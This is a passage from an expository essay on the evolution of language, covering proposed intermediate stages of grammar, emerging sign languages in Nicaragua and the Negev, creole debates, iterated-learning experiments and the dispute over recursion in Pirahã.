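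The psychologist David Premack doubted that complex syntax would have given hunters any advantage over a simpler system. Pinker and Bloom reply that it matters whether a speaker can say that a distant region has animals people can eat or animals that can eat people. Even a short sentence like *I think he left* puts one sentence inside another, and people who depend on each other need such sentences to talk about what others think.

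### Jackendoff's nine steps

Hobbs (2005), in *The Origin and Evolution of Language*, thinks much of the mystery of language's origin comes from the difficulty of imagining the intermediate stages. In 1999, the linguist Ray Jackendoff tried to fill in these stages by dividing the evolution of language into nine steps, which he developed further in a 2002 book. The steps in this table are his, but the examples are invented.

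| Step | Example | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbols that are not tied to one situation | *Pirate!* | The same word can be a warning, a question or a remark |
| An open vocabulary | *Emma, binoculars, rain…* | People can keep adding words |
| Words made of meaningless sounds | *pat, tap, apt* | A few sounds give thousands of distinct words |
| Combining symbols | *Emma pirate* | Connects two things, but the listener has to guess how |
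| Meaning from position | *Emma see pirate* | Whoever acts comes first, so Emma does the seeing |
| Phrases inside phrases | *pirate with binoculars see Emma* | A whole phrase can take the place of a word |
| Words for abstract relations | *Emma hide because pirate come* | Reasons, times and conditions |
| Inflection | *Emma saw pirates* | Word forms show time and number |
| Grammatical relations, such as subject | *The pirate was seen by Emma* | The subject need not be the one who acts |

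Jackendoff places protolanguage at about the fifth step. He orders the steps only partially. An open vocabulary could have come before or after the first combinations, for example, and he sees no reason to put inflection earlier or later than the rest of syntax.

The step from single sounds to words made of several sounds has some mathematical support. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, show that if every message has its own sound, adding sounds makes them harder to tell apart, so the amount that people can communicate reaches a limit. Stringing sounds together into longer words removes that limit.

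As evidence, Jackendoff points to "fossils" of the earlier steps in modern languages. *Ouch*, *shh* and *hello* are complete utterances without any syntax. Listeners need common sense to work out how the parts of a compound noun are related: a snowman is made of snow, but a garbage man collects garbage. Jackendoff also draws on a study by Wolfgang Klein and Clive Perdue of immigrant workers who picked up a new language without lessons. All of them reached a stage where they had plenty of words and a rule for mentioning whoever acts first in the sentence, but no inflection or subordinate clauses, and some never got past it.

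Ljiljana Progovac, another linguist, finds fossils of early grammar in two-word constructions such as *problem solved* and *me first*, which have no tense. English also has verb-noun compounds like *killjoy* and *crybaby*. A killjoy kills joy, but a crybaby is a baby who cries, so the form doesn't show whether the noun does something or has something done to it. Progovac proposes that an early grammar worked entirely this way, joining one verb to one noun, and that later grammars added layers to it. Many of these compounds are insults, and she suggests that sexual selection may have favoured people who were good at inventing them.

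### Where the first words came from

Jackendoff and Progovac both assume that words came first and people then combined them. The linguist Alison Wray and the archaeologist Steven Mithen favor the idea of a holistic protolanguage, in which each signal stood for a whole message and people later broke the signals into parts. If *mabipu* meant "give the meat to her" and *kobita* meant "stay away from her", a listener might notice that both contain *bi* and start using it for "her".

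Kirby's model lends this some support, because it shows that learners can create structure that was not there before. But *bi* would also turn up by chance in messages that had nothing to do with her, and some messages about her would lack it, so learners would need to ignore a great many counterexamples.

Other researchers think the first messages were gestures. People can guess the meaning of a mimed action, so it is easier to see how communication could have started without agreed words. But gestures also depend on convention. Pinker and Bloom mention that the sign for "tree" in American Sign Language resembles a tree waving in the wind, while the Chinese sign traces the trunk. Speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, which could explain why it later replaced gesture. Gestural accounts mainly concern the medium, so they are compatible with either kind of protolanguage.

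Derek Bickerton, who proposed an influential account of protolanguage in 1990, doubts that animal calls could have developed gradually into language. In *Language and Evolution*, he argues that an utterance either says something about something or it does not. In *pirate sleep*, for example, one word picks out the pirate and the other comments on him. The linguist Charles Hockett had suggested that an ancestor who found food and danger together might have combined half of the food call with half of the danger call. The result would be a new call for a new situation, but neither half would comment on the other.

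Bickerton's account is partly gradual and partly sudden. He believes our ancestors used protolanguage for a very long time and then moved to syntax quickly. His account of syntax is therefore fairly close to Berwick and Chomsky's, but he thinks words existed long before syntax and originally served communication.

In their review of *Why Only Us*, Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace (2017) consider the lack of any such history the book's central flaw. Merge needs something to combine, so a theory of syntax alone leaves half the problem unsolved.

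Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace look for the missing half in social life, since children learn words only from other people. Babies and their carers share feelings in rhythmic exchanges during the first six months. Once babies can crawl, the pairs begin to attend to the same objects, which gives words something to refer to. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace draw on the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy for the evolutionary past. She argues that *Homo erectus* raised children cooperatively and that this built trust. They also endorse Bickerton's proposal that scavengers who found a large carcass needed help to claim it, and had to tell others what the animal was and where it lay. Signals would then have begun to refer to things out of sight.

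This is a reasonable account of why such signals were useful, but it doesn't explain how words arose. Honeybees direct their nestmates to food that is out of sight without having developed a vocabulary. Jackendoff's sequence has the same gap, because it begins with symbols and he declines to speculate about how they arose. The objection to Berwick and Chomsky is fair, but it also applies to several gradual accounts. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace also accept that the last part of the process was probably rapid and fell within roughly the past 100,000 years.

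### When there is enough to say

Even with words available, combining them is not always worthwhile. Martin Nowak, Joshua Plotkin and Vincent Jansen published a model of this in 2000, and Plotkin and Nowak set it out again a year later. As with the skill of making a tool, a word survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other person on average. For a given word, that number is

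R = b·q·φ

where b is the number of occasions on which a person can learn a word during their life, q is the chance of remembering it after one occasion, and φ is the word's share of everything people say. If R is above 1, the proportion of people who know the word settles at 1 − 1/R. Otherwise the word dies out. If all words are equally common, a population can keep no more than b·q of them.

Suppose people want to talk about 10 objects, each of which can do 10 things, which makes 100 possible events. They need 100 signals if each event has its own, but only 20 words if they combine a noun with a verb. Each of the 20 words comes up much more often than any of the 100 signals, so more people learn it. The disadvantage is that a sentence fails if the speaker or the listener doesn't know one of the words.

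For n objects and n actions, Plotkin and Nowak find that selection favours combining when

n > 3q / (p·q_s)

Here p is the fraction of possible events that occur and are worth talking about, and q_s is the chance of remembering a noun or verb. q_s may be a little lower than q because the learner also has to remember how the word combines with others. If q_s equals q and every combination occurs, the threshold is three objects and three actions. Stumpf gives an example below this threshold in *Language's place in nature*. Lions and zebras that run or sleep make four events. Naming each event separately takes four words, and so does describing them with two nouns and two verbs, so grammar saves nothing.

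Their formulas also show how the benefit grows. The table assumes that q_s equals q, that all combinations are equally common, and that b·q is 1,000, as it would be if people had 10,000 occasions to learn and a one in ten chance of remembering each time.

| Objects × actions | Whole signals needed | Words needed | Chance that two people both know the whole signal | Chance that two people both know the noun and verb |
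| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 6 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 20 | 81% | 94% |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 60 | 1% | 83% |

This tipping point doesn't require a large mutation. The number of events worth talking about can rise smoothly, perhaps because social life becomes more complicated, as Plotkin and Nowak suggest. Once that number crosses the threshold, selection starts to favour a skill it previously worked against. This makes almost no difference at first. The dramatic change comes much later, when the number of events approaches the 1,000 signals that the population can maintain. A holistic protolanguage would have run into the same limit.

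The model is a limited guide to human syntax. Its sentences have one noun and one verb, so it covers the step from *pirate* to *pirate sleep*, but not the step to phrases inside phrases. It also compares two established systems and doesn't show how the first person to combine words was understood, although Pinker and Bloom's point about guessing helps explain this.

If three objects and three actions can be enough to favor syntax, we might expect it to be common in animals. Plotkin and Nowak reply that other species probably have too few events worth communicating about. The advantage of syntax depends on how many different events each word appears in. If only 20 of the 100 combinations in the example ever occurred, whole signals would still be better. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would mean counting the events that are worth communicating about for another species.

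### A threshold in Homo erectus?

In *Language as a mental capacity*, Hillert (2026) proposes a threshold in the brain itself, arguing that the capacity for language developed gradually across the primate lineage, but that early *Homo erectus* reached the level needed for symbols, and perhaps basic syntax, about 1.8 million years ago. Better food, greater mobility and more social learning supposedly reinforced each other and brain growth.

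The increase in brain size at that date was not unusually large. In Hillert's figures, average brain mass goes from 400 grams in *Australopithecus* to 600 in *Homo habilis*, 775 in *Homo rudolfensis* and 930 in early *Homo erectus*. The increases are 50%, 29% and 20%, so the step to *Homo erectus* is the smallest. Hillert also estimates that early *Homo erectus* had 59 billion neurons and 333 trillion connections. But these numbers are roughly what you get by scaling down a modern human brain in proportion to its mass, so they are not separate evidence.

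The genetic evidence has a similar problem. Hillert points to an extra copy of the gene SRGAP2, which may have helped complex neural networks develop. But Hillert also associates this copy with *Homo habilis*, a million years earlier. The tools fit the date better, since the oldest known Acheulean tools, which include two-sided handaxes, are about 1.76 million years old. Making them involved planning a sequence of actions, though not necessarily language.

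*Homo naledi*, which lived about 340,000 years ago, is a problem for any threshold based on brain size. Its brain was only 538 grams, yet Hillert says it seems to have behaved in relatively complex ways. Hillert calls the fossil and archaeological evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and even "suggestive" overstates the support for the specific date of 1.8 million years ago. *Homo erectus* may well have had words, but nothing in these data shows that brains first became capable of them at that time.

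### Can the stages be checked?

Proponents of a gradual origin have the most trouble showing that their proposed stages are more than plausible. Darwin could support his sequence for the eye with living animals that have simpler eyes, but no living species has a simpler version of human grammar. Tourists and headline writers show that partial grammars are useful, although they all have modern brains and a full language. Their example is enough to counter the objection that intermediate stages were impossible, but not to show that those stages occurred.

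Apes and adult learners provide somewhat better evidence. Apes trained to use symbols learn a few hundred at most and combine some of them, while adults learning a second language often acquire thousands of words but very little grammar. So learners can acquire vocabulary without much grammar, as Jackendoff's scheme requires. But this doesn't show that the two abilities evolved at different times.

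The fossils in modern grammar are harder to interpret. *Problem solved* could simply be a shortened form of *the problem is solved*. *Me first* is a better example for Progovac, since shortening *I am first* would give *I first*. But this shows only that the construction has its own simple structure, which could be recent. A very old construction should be easy for children to learn and should survive some kinds of brain damage, but so should a simple construction of any age.

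Parts of Jackendoff's order are also true by definition. People had to combine symbols before they could use the order of symbols to convey meaning, so finding that combination came first would not confirm the theory. Bickerton doubts that some of the stages are independent of each other, and objects that Jackendoff doesn't explain what advantage they brought.

Pinker and Bloom admit that there are no conclusive data on the intermediate steps. The sudden account has the same problem, because nobody has observed the mutation for Merge. A real test would need something that can be dated without relying on how simple it looks, such as a gene variant that affects inflection but not word order. Finding that such variants spread at widely separated times would be good evidence for separate steps.

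## New sign languages, creoles and the cultural growth of grammar

Linguists have watched grammar appear in new languages within a single lifetime. These languages are the main evidence for the cultural account of how grammar arose.

Arnon and colleagues give the most recent version of this account in their biocultural framework. They treat language as a combination of abilities with separate evolutionary histories, such as learning new sounds and wanting to share information, and they reject as untenable the idea that a single mutation produced it. Biology and culture can also drive each other. When a community's language becomes more complex, people who learn it easily have an advantage, and as their genes spread, the community can sustain a still more complex language. A gradualist could accept all of this, but the cultural account adds that some grammatical structure comes from repeated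 learning and use, so genes don't have to specify it.

### From homesign to Nicaraguan Sign Language

Deaf children whose families don't sign can't hear the language around them and have no other to learn. Many of them invent a gesture system, known as homesign. Arnon and colleagues report that child homesigners in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua consistently put the object before the action, signing *grape eat* rather than *eat grape*. Homesign even has some hierarchical structure. But the people around these children don't use it themselves.

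Before the 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans stayed at home and rarely met, and no sign language developed. In 1977 an expanded special school opened in Managua, the capital, with about 50 deaf pupils. By 1981, when a vocational school also opened, there were more than 200. The teachers taught in Spanish with little success, but the pupils signed to each other, and each year's new children learned from the older ones.

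A stable vocabulary appeared only after homesigners came together, and only the learners who came later regularly used space to show who was involved. If a signer makes *see* and *chase* towards the same spot, for example, the viewer can tell that the same person was seen and chased.

*Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) measured one such change. When a ball rolls down a hill, its manner of movement (rolling) and its path (down) occur together. A hand can show both at once by circling as it descends, whereas English has separate words for them. The researchers showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three cohorts, and to ten hearing Spanish speakers. In one scene, which Siegal describes in a commentary, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep road. Each participant retold the story to a peer. The researchers examined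 every description that included both manner and path, and for the hearing group they counted only gestures, not speech.

| Group | First exposed to the language | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish speakers' gestures | – | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort | Before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort | 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort | After 1993 | 38% | 73% |

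Some rows add up to more than 100% because a single description can do both. Nearly all the change came between the first and second cohorts, and the third went no further.

Separating manner from path creates ambiguity, since *roll descend* could also mean that the cat rolled and then descended. Signers can avoid this by repeating the first sign. In *roll descend roll*, the two *roll* signs form a frame around *descend*, and the whole phrase can go inside another frame, as in *waddle roll descend roll waddle*. Seventeen of the 30 signers used frames, including four from the first cohort. None of the Spanish speakers did, so the children can't have copied this hierarchical structure from the gestures around them.

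Senghas and colleagues infer that children are inclined to break events into parts and put the parts in sequence, and that this ability declines in adolescence. The first cohort were already teenagers when younger children changed the language, and never fully adopted the changes. Their inference assumes that today's adults sign as they did twenty years earlier, which is reasonable but hard to check. Young children may not be essential to this change. In experiments that Arnon and colleagues review, hearing people who had to gesture without speaking first showed the manner and path of a movement together, but separated them more as they communicated with a partner or learned from earlier participants. However, many of them already spoke languages that make the same separation.

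### A slower case in the Negev

In the 1930s, four deaf siblings were born in Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village in the Negev desert in Israel. Their deafness was hereditary, and about 130 of the 4,000 villagers are now deaf. Many hearing relatives also sign, so children born after the first generation grew up with adults who already signed.

Sandler, Meir and colleagues (2005), in *The emergence of grammar*, recorded eight second-generation signers. The verb came last in 136 of 158 clauses, as in *woman apple give*, and whenever a clause had both a subject and an object, the subject came first. The signers can't have taken this order from the local Arabic or from Hebrew, which both put the verb before the object. A later count, in *Language emergence* by Sandler, Aronoff and colleagues, found the order subject, object, verb in only 61% of clauses with at least two participants, so the order was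 more a strong tendency than a rule.

Other parts of the grammar took longer. In a story recorded on video in 1994, one of the original four siblings used the signs *shoot, horse fall, eye fall-out*. Even his son could not tell whether the horse or the rider had lost an eye. Older signers of the second generation mostly produced independent clauses too. Signers about 20 years younger linked clauses in half to three-quarters of their utterances, for example by raising their eyebrows and moving their heads forward to mark an *if* clause.

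After 75 years the language still had no inflection, and signers varied considerably in how they formed the same sign. Some made *dog* near the mouth and others in front of the chest, a difference that is used to tell words apart in Israeli Sign Language. One family showed how signs might become more uniform. The usual sign for "egg" is *chicken* followed by *oval object*, but a young girl in this family fused the two into one short sign whose origin a stranger could not guess.

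Sandler and colleagues conclude that languages emerge gradually, with some parts developing well before others, though they had expected complex grammar to appear quickly and throughout the village. They contrast their conclusion with a claim by Judy Kegl and others that in Nicaragua "a signed creole abruptly came into being".

The two cases may be more alike than this suggests, because researchers have mostly measured different features in each. When they measured the same feature, the results were similar. Older Al-Sayyid signers often avoid putting two people in one clause, and sign *girl stand, man ball throw, girl catch*. In Nicaragua, the first cohort signed *man push woman fall*, and even the second cohort never used just one verb with two people. Group size may explain some of the remaining difference. Al-Sayyid's first generation had fewer than ten deaf people, and Arnon and colleagues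 cite experiments in which larger groups developed systematic languages faster.

### Did children invent the creoles?

Research on creoles popularized the idea that children can create a full language in one generation. Adults who share no language, such as workers on a plantation, may improvise a simple one, called a pidgin. On the traditional view, a creole develops when children grow up with a pidgin and turn it into a full language.

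Bickerton (1984), in *The language bioprogram hypothesis*, proposed that children who grow up around a pidgin hear too little grammar to copy and that an inborn program supplies the rest. His main example was Hawaii, where he argued that a creole had developed from a pidgin in a single generation. The program would also explain why creoles spoken far apart resemble each other. Many of them put small words before the verb to mark past time, possibility and ongoing action, in that order.

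The linguists Salikoko Mufwene and Michel DeGraff reject the idea that creoles need a special explanation. Mufwene argues that creoles developed gradually from colonial varieties of European languages, much as French developed from Latin, and did not start as pidgins. In *Linguists' most dangerous myth* (2005), DeGraff attacks the belief that creoles form an exceptional class. DeGraff, who speaks Haitian Creole, jokes in a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare that switching to it from English must turn him from a modern human into a primitive one. In *A Null Theory of Creole Formation Based on Universal Grammar*, he and Enoch Aboh argue that ordinary language learning is enough to explain how creoles form.

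Creoles clearly inherit some of their grammar. Haitian Creole puts the article after the noun, as in *liv la*, "the book". French speakers say *ce livre-là* for "that book", and Fongbe, a West African language that many of the people enslaved in Haiti spoke, also puts its article last. Haitian children therefore did not need an inborn program to arrive at this order.

Hawaii is no longer a clear case either. *Recent evidence against the Language Bioprogram Hypothesis* (2007) challenges Bickerton's claims that the creole formed in one generation, that children had to go beyond what they heard, and that its distinctive features did not come from their ancestors' languages. Historical research by Sarah Roberts suggests that it took two generations to form, because most of the first children born to immigrants in Hawaii also kept their parents' languages. In *Reconsidering Creole exceptionalism*,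 Bickerton replied that DeGraff's theory was a century old and had convinced only a handful of specialists, neither of which is much evidence against it.

Word order is another reason for doubt. Most creoles put the verb between the subject and the object, as English, French and Portuguese do. Homesigners and Al-Sayyid signers, who had no such model, tend to put the verb last. If an inborn program set the order whenever children lacked a model, we might expect creoles and these sign systems to share the same order. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the preferred order may differ between gesture and speech, but it suggests that the word order of creoles came from their source languages. New sign languages are therefore better evidence than creoles of what people can create for themselves.

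### Passing a language down in the laboratory

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of the previous one. Kirby had shown with a computer model that this process could create structure among simulated learners. Kirby, Cornish and Smith tested it on people in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008).

The researchers made 27 pictures by combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion, and gave each picture a random made-up word. The first participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words, then named all 27. The researchers took these answers as the new language and taught 14 of them, chosen at random, to the next participant. They ran four chains of ten people. Participants thought they were learning an alien language, and none guessed that their answers would go to someone else.

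In one chain the language changed as follows:

- Generation 4: *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally, and the other words followed no clear pattern.
- Generation 6: *poi* covered most spiralling objects, but spiralling squares and triangles were *tupin* if blue and *tupim* if red.
- Generation 7: only the blue triangle and the red square were still exceptions.
- Generation 8: every spiralling object was *poi*, and bouncing objects had a different word for each shape.

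The last two participants kept this system. It has only five words, so someone who has seen half of the pictures can usually work out the rest.

General words outlasted specific ones because each person's lessons included only 14 pictures. A word for a single picture has a 48% chance of being absent from the next person's lessons, and is then lost unless the learner happens to reinvent it. The chance of being absent is about 10% for a word that covers three pictures and about 1 in 6,600 for one that covers nine.

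The resulting languages were easy to learn but bad for communication, and one chain ended with just two words. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues added a filter. If a participant had used one word for several pictures, the next participant saw it with only one of them. The chains now ended with between 12 and 23 words. By the ninth generation, one language had words made of three parts, for colour, shape and motion, with a single exception. In such a system, a learner who knows the nine possible parts can name all 27 pictures, including ones they have never seen.

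The participants were university students who already spoke languages with meaningful parts. Kirby and colleagues reply that if people had merely imposed their own grammar, both experiments would have produced the same kind of language. The difference shows that transmission mattered, but the students may still have found words with parts unusually easy to notice and learn. The experiment shows how compositional structure can grow, but not syntax or recursion, because its words have only three slots and no phrases inside phrases.

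### How a weak preference becomes a rule

Repeated learning can also turn a slight preference into a near-universal pattern. Suppose that a language puts either the object or the verb first, and that adults follow their language's order 90% of the time. Each child starts out considering object-first 51% likely, hears two sentences from one adult, and then adopts whichever order is more probable.

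If both sentences have the same order, they easily outweigh this preference. If they differ, they cancel out and the preference decides.

- The child of an object-first adult becomes verb-first only after hearing two verb-first sentences, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- The child of a verb-first adult stays verb-first only after hearing two verb-first sentences, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other 19% switch.

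The share of object-first speakers, x, settles where the switches in each direction balance:

0.01·x = 0.19·(1 − x), so x = 0.95

A 51% preference for object-first order in each child produces a 95% object-first majority in the population. If everyone starts out verb-first, object-first speakers make up 64% after five generations and 85% after ten. Children with an initial preference of 98% would produce the same result, because two verb-first sentences would still be just enough to change their minds.

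If a weak innate bias and a strong one lead to the same languages, natural selection won't maintain the strong one, and mutations will tend to erode it. Arnon and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning and evolution suggested the opposite. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, for instance, selection favoured each additional correct connection at birth. But the correct connections in that simulation were fixed in advance, whereas languages can change to suit the people who learn them.

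Learners do not always amplify an initial preference. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that if learners choose each language with the probability they assign to it, instead of always choosing the most probable one, the population ends up matching the initial preference, which is 51% in the example. Nobody knows which kind of learner better describes children acquiring grammar.

### Baboons with a reason to copy

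If repeated learning creates structure so readily, we might expect other animals to have more of it, and some songbirds do. Arnon and colleagues describe zebra finches that sang harshly because they grew up without hearing normal song. When young birds learned from these finches, and others learned from those young birds, the song returned to the species' usual form within a few generations.

Monkeys don't normally pass on a communication system in this way, so Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, set up chains of baboons that passed on visual patterns. Each baboon saw a grid of 16 squares, four of them red, for 0.4 seconds and then had to touch the squares that had been red. It received grains of wheat if it got at least three right. The pattern it touched became the target for the next baboon. Each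 chain started with 50 random patterns and ran for 12 generations.

More and more of the patterns became tetrominoes, the connected four-square shapes used in Tetris, although only 113 of the 1,820 possible patterns are tetrominoes. The share of patterns that the baboons copied perfectly rose from 37% to 72%. When the grids were random, the baboons did worse on tetrominoes than on other patterns. Tetrominoes became easier only when many of the other patterns in the set were tetrominoes too.

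The baboons copied for food, and their patterns meant nothing, so the result was far from a language. But the experiment shows that structure can grow without a human brain once something makes the animals copy. Arnon and colleagues suggest that humans and songbirds find copying rewarding in itself. A change in motivation may therefore have been as important to the origin of language as a change in the ability to handle grammar.

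### Modern brains and ancient languages

All the people in these studies had modern human brains. Aronoff, Meir and colleagues (2008) still expect the youngest languages to be closer to protolanguage than others, because their creators had no language to copy. The oldest Al-Sayyid story looks like protolanguage because its clauses are very short and nothing links them. But the man who told it could report other people's conversations and describe events from long before, and speakers of a protolanguage might not have been able to do either.

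Arnon and colleagues propose using homesign to separate biology from culture, by attributing what isolated children produce to their biology and treating anything that appears only in a community as probably needing cultural evolution. This rule of thumb is useful, but it doesn't show that the biology is specific to language. Signing the grape before the eating, for example, could come from a general way of thinking about events. Senghas and colleagues argue that their results at least rule out a purely cultural account, since children must have learning abilities that let them restructure a language. They suspect that languages and learning abilities shaped each other.

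The speed at which grammar grows today is not evidence that the capacity for grammar arose suddenly. Children in Managua would inherit that capacity whether one mutation completed it 200,000 years ago or it evolved over two million years. But the new languages can show that some steps in a scheme like Jackendoff's, such as using word order to show who did what, may not have needed their own genetic changes.

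The speed at which new sign languages emerge is a problem for the idea that people had Merge for 100,000 years before they began to externalize it. Homesigners express themselves in structured gestures even though nobody shares their system, and once a few dozen of them met, they had the beginnings of a language within years. The time needed to develop a grammar therefore can't explain such a long delay. If there was such a delay, early humans must have lacked something else that these children have, perhaps the urge to tell others what they think, and Merge was not the last biological change that language required.

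## Recursion, the Pirahã and animal evidence

The children in Managua brought more to their new language than Merge, and researchers disagree about how much of what they brought is unique to humans. In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) suggest that very little of it may be. They divide the language faculty into a broad part, which includes speech, hearing and concepts, and a narrow part, which builds sentences. They hypothesize that only the narrow part is unique to humans, and that it consists only of recursion and its links to sound and meaning.

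There were good reasons to be wary of long lists of traits thought to be unique to human language. People hear a sharp boundary between sounds like *b* and *p* even when the sound changes smoothly, and researchers took this for a special adaptation to speech until they found it in chinchillas. Some other mammals also have a lowered larynx, although they don't talk.

The hypothesis doesn't require a sudden origin. Hauser and colleagues point out that a gap between living species could have opened gradually. They also suggest that recursion may have evolved for navigation, number or social relationships, in which case researchers who study only animal calls could miss evidence of it.

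### What else might be special

Pinker and Jackendoff (2005), in *The faculty of language*, reply that recursion is one special part of language among many:

- Speakers can string syllables together without limit, but a syllable can't contain another syllable, so sound systems are open-ended without being recursive.
- An ordinary speaker knows about 50,000 words, over 100 times the most generous estimates for trained apes.
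- Many languages use word endings to show who did what to whom. These endings don't contain other endings of the same kind.
- Humans control their breath and tongue far more finely than other primates, and babies babble without being taught.

They also cite an experiment which suggests that children expect everyone to know the same words but not the same facts. An adult called an unfamiliar object a *mep* while a second adult was out of earshot. When the second adult asked for a *jop*, children assumed she meant a different object, because otherwise she would have said *mep*. When the adults mentioned facts instead, such as "my sister gave it to me", the children did not make this assumption.

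Defenders of the recursion hypothesis answer that much of Pinker and Jackendoff's list has parallels in other species or other human abilities. Songbirds copy sounds, for example, and music has rhythm and pitch. Anything with such a parallel belongs, by definition, to the broad faculty. But birds are not our ancestors, so humans had to evolve the copying of sounds separately. The list is therefore more useful for the history of language than asking whether other species have something similar. Hauser and colleagues also concede that key aspects of words may be distinctively human, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of their hypothesis.

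### A language without embedding?

The Pirahã are a few hundred hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. The linguist Daniel Everett has worked with them since 1977 and speaks their language. In *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã*, Everett (2005) claims that Pirahã has no embedding, by which he means putting a phrase inside another of the same type, such as a sentence inside a sentence. He stresses that the language is not primitive, since its verbs may have more than 16 classes of suffix.

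Most of the argument is about whether two pieces of speech form one sentence or two separate ones. The table shows four of Everett's examples in word-for-word English translation, with paraphrases of the two possible analyses.

| Meaning | Pirahã, word for word | With embedding | Side by side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He knows how to make arrows well | he sees-well arrow-making | He knows well (how to make arrows) | He knows it well. Arrow-making. |
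| I said that Kó'oí intends to leave | my-saying Kó'oí he intends-to-leave | I said (that Kó'oí intends to leave) | My words: Kó'oí intends to leave. |
| If it rains, I will not go | raining I go-not | (If it rains) I will not go | Rain. I don't go. |
| I want the hammock that Chico sold | I hammock want. Chico he what sold | I want the hammock (that Chico sold) | I want the hammock. Chico sold it. |

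Everett prefers the last column for grammatical reasons. Pirahã objects normally come before the verb, but "arrow-making" can only follow the verb or come before the whole clause. Pirahã speakers reject "he arrow-making sees-well", which should be acceptable if "arrow-making" were an ordinary object.

However, this test isn't decisive. In German subordinate clauses, a noun object normally comes before the verb (*because he the book knows*), but a clause serving as the object comes after it (*because he knows that she comes*). *That she comes* is still considered part of the same sentence. The comparison works only if "arrow-making" is a clause and not just a noun, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

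Everett's other test uses questions. The Pirahã can say "I really watched the foreigner fishing", but when he tried to ask "What did you watch him pull out?", they looked at him blankly. He infers that the watching and the fishing are in separate sentences. But a failed question doesn't show that there was no embedding, because languages often block questions about part of an embedded clause. English speakers can't ask *What did you meet the man who sold?*, for example, even though *who sold* is certainly embedded.

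Possessives are a clearer case. Pirahã allows "Kó'oí's son" but not "Kó'oí's son's daughter". To convey the second, a speaker names the son and then identifies him in a separate statement: "That is 'Ísaabi's daughter. Kó'oí's son being the same." Everett thinks one possessor is enough because all Pirahã know each other.

Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009), in *Pirahã Exceptionality*, answer that such limits are ordinary. German also limits the stacking of possessors before a noun. Speakers can say *Hans's car*, but for *Hans's car's engine* they need a different construction, *the engine of Hans's car*. A limit in one construction therefore doesn't rule out embedding in others. The comparison is imperfect, though, because German's second construction still embeds one possessor inside another, while Everett's Pirahã example uses two statements.

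Nevins and colleagues rely mainly on Everett's own descriptions from the 1980s, which they find consistent with the examples he published in 2005. They see strong evidence for embedded clauses in the word order and meaning of Pirahã sentences, though they admit that the "my saying" construction looks unusual. Everett says that his 2005 paper replaces his earlier work, but Nevins and colleagues object that the paper doesn't explain why the old examples no longer support his earlier analysis.

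Everett (2013) rejects the reanalysis in *The shrinking Chomskyan corner*. He maintains that his critics offer no plausible alternative and that Pirahã syntax lacks recursion. In *Daniel Everett on Pirahã syntax*, Pullum (2024) largely agrees with Everett. Pullum also notes that linguists have made similar claims about many other languages, so Pirahã may be less exceptional than its fame or Everett's original paper suggests.

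### Looking for embedding in ordinary speech

In *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* (2016), Richard Futrell, Laura Stearns and colleagues analyzed recorded stories rather than asking speakers whether they would accept a sentence. Their collection had about 1,100 sentences from stories that Everett and the missionary Steve Sheldon had recorded. They looked for clauses inside clauses, possessors inside possessors and several related patterns, and found no unambiguous case. They concluded that a grammar without recursion could plausibly account for the whole collection, but that other grammars could too.

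If a construction appears in one of every 100 sentences, the chance of missing it in 1,100 independent sentences is only about 1 in 60,000. If it appears in one of every 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 3. The search is therefore good evidence that clear embedding is rare in Pirahã stories, but weak evidence that Pirahã grammar forbids it.

The word "unambiguous" matters too, because someone has to decide where each sentence ends before anyone can count the clauses inside it, and the two sides disagree about where sentences end. Everett, a co-author, also supplied much of the knowledge of Pirahã on which the translations depend. In 2005 he acknowledged that other linguists could not check his claims about meaning without learning to speak the language. More recordings would help only if people who disagree about the grammar first agreed on what counts as embedding.

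### Can culture explain it?

Everett attributes the lack of embedding to a cultural rule that the Pirahã talk only about immediate experience, meaning what they or another living person has witnessed. In his account, the rule excludes embedding by limiting each utterance to one event. He thinks the same rule explains other gaps, such as the absence of number words and creation myths.

Nevins and colleagues show that restricting speech to immediate experience would not limit each sentence to one event, and that limiting each sentence to one event would not rule out recursion. Suppose a man says a boat is coming, and a woman who heard him reports, "He said that a boat is coming." She witnessed his remark and he witnessed the boat, so she has kept to immediate experience, but her sentence describes two events. "Mary's brother's canoe has a hole" describes a single state of affairs, yet it has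 one possessor inside another, so a ban on describing two events at once would not exclude it.

They also point out that German and several other languages share features of Pirahã grammar without sharing its culture. Everett (2009) replies that this misreads his argument. He claims that Pirahã culture produces the grammatical gaps, not that every language with such gaps must have the same culture. He is right about the logic, since two languages can lack the same thing for different reasons. But his reply doesn't explain how the cultural rule would exclude the canoe sentence. Stronger evidence would come from a survey of many cultures showing that those with such a rule tend to have languages without embedding.

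### What Pirahã could settle

Participants in the dispute over Pirahã confuse whether a language uses embedding, whether its speakers could learn to use embedding, and whether the operation that builds its sentences is recursive.

If Everett's analysis of Pirahã is right, not every language embeds phrases inside phrases. Hauser and colleagues wrote that all natural languages have long-distance hierarchical relationships, which come from this kind of embedding. Everett's analysis contradicts this, so he has some grounds for saying that Pirahã falsifies their prediction.

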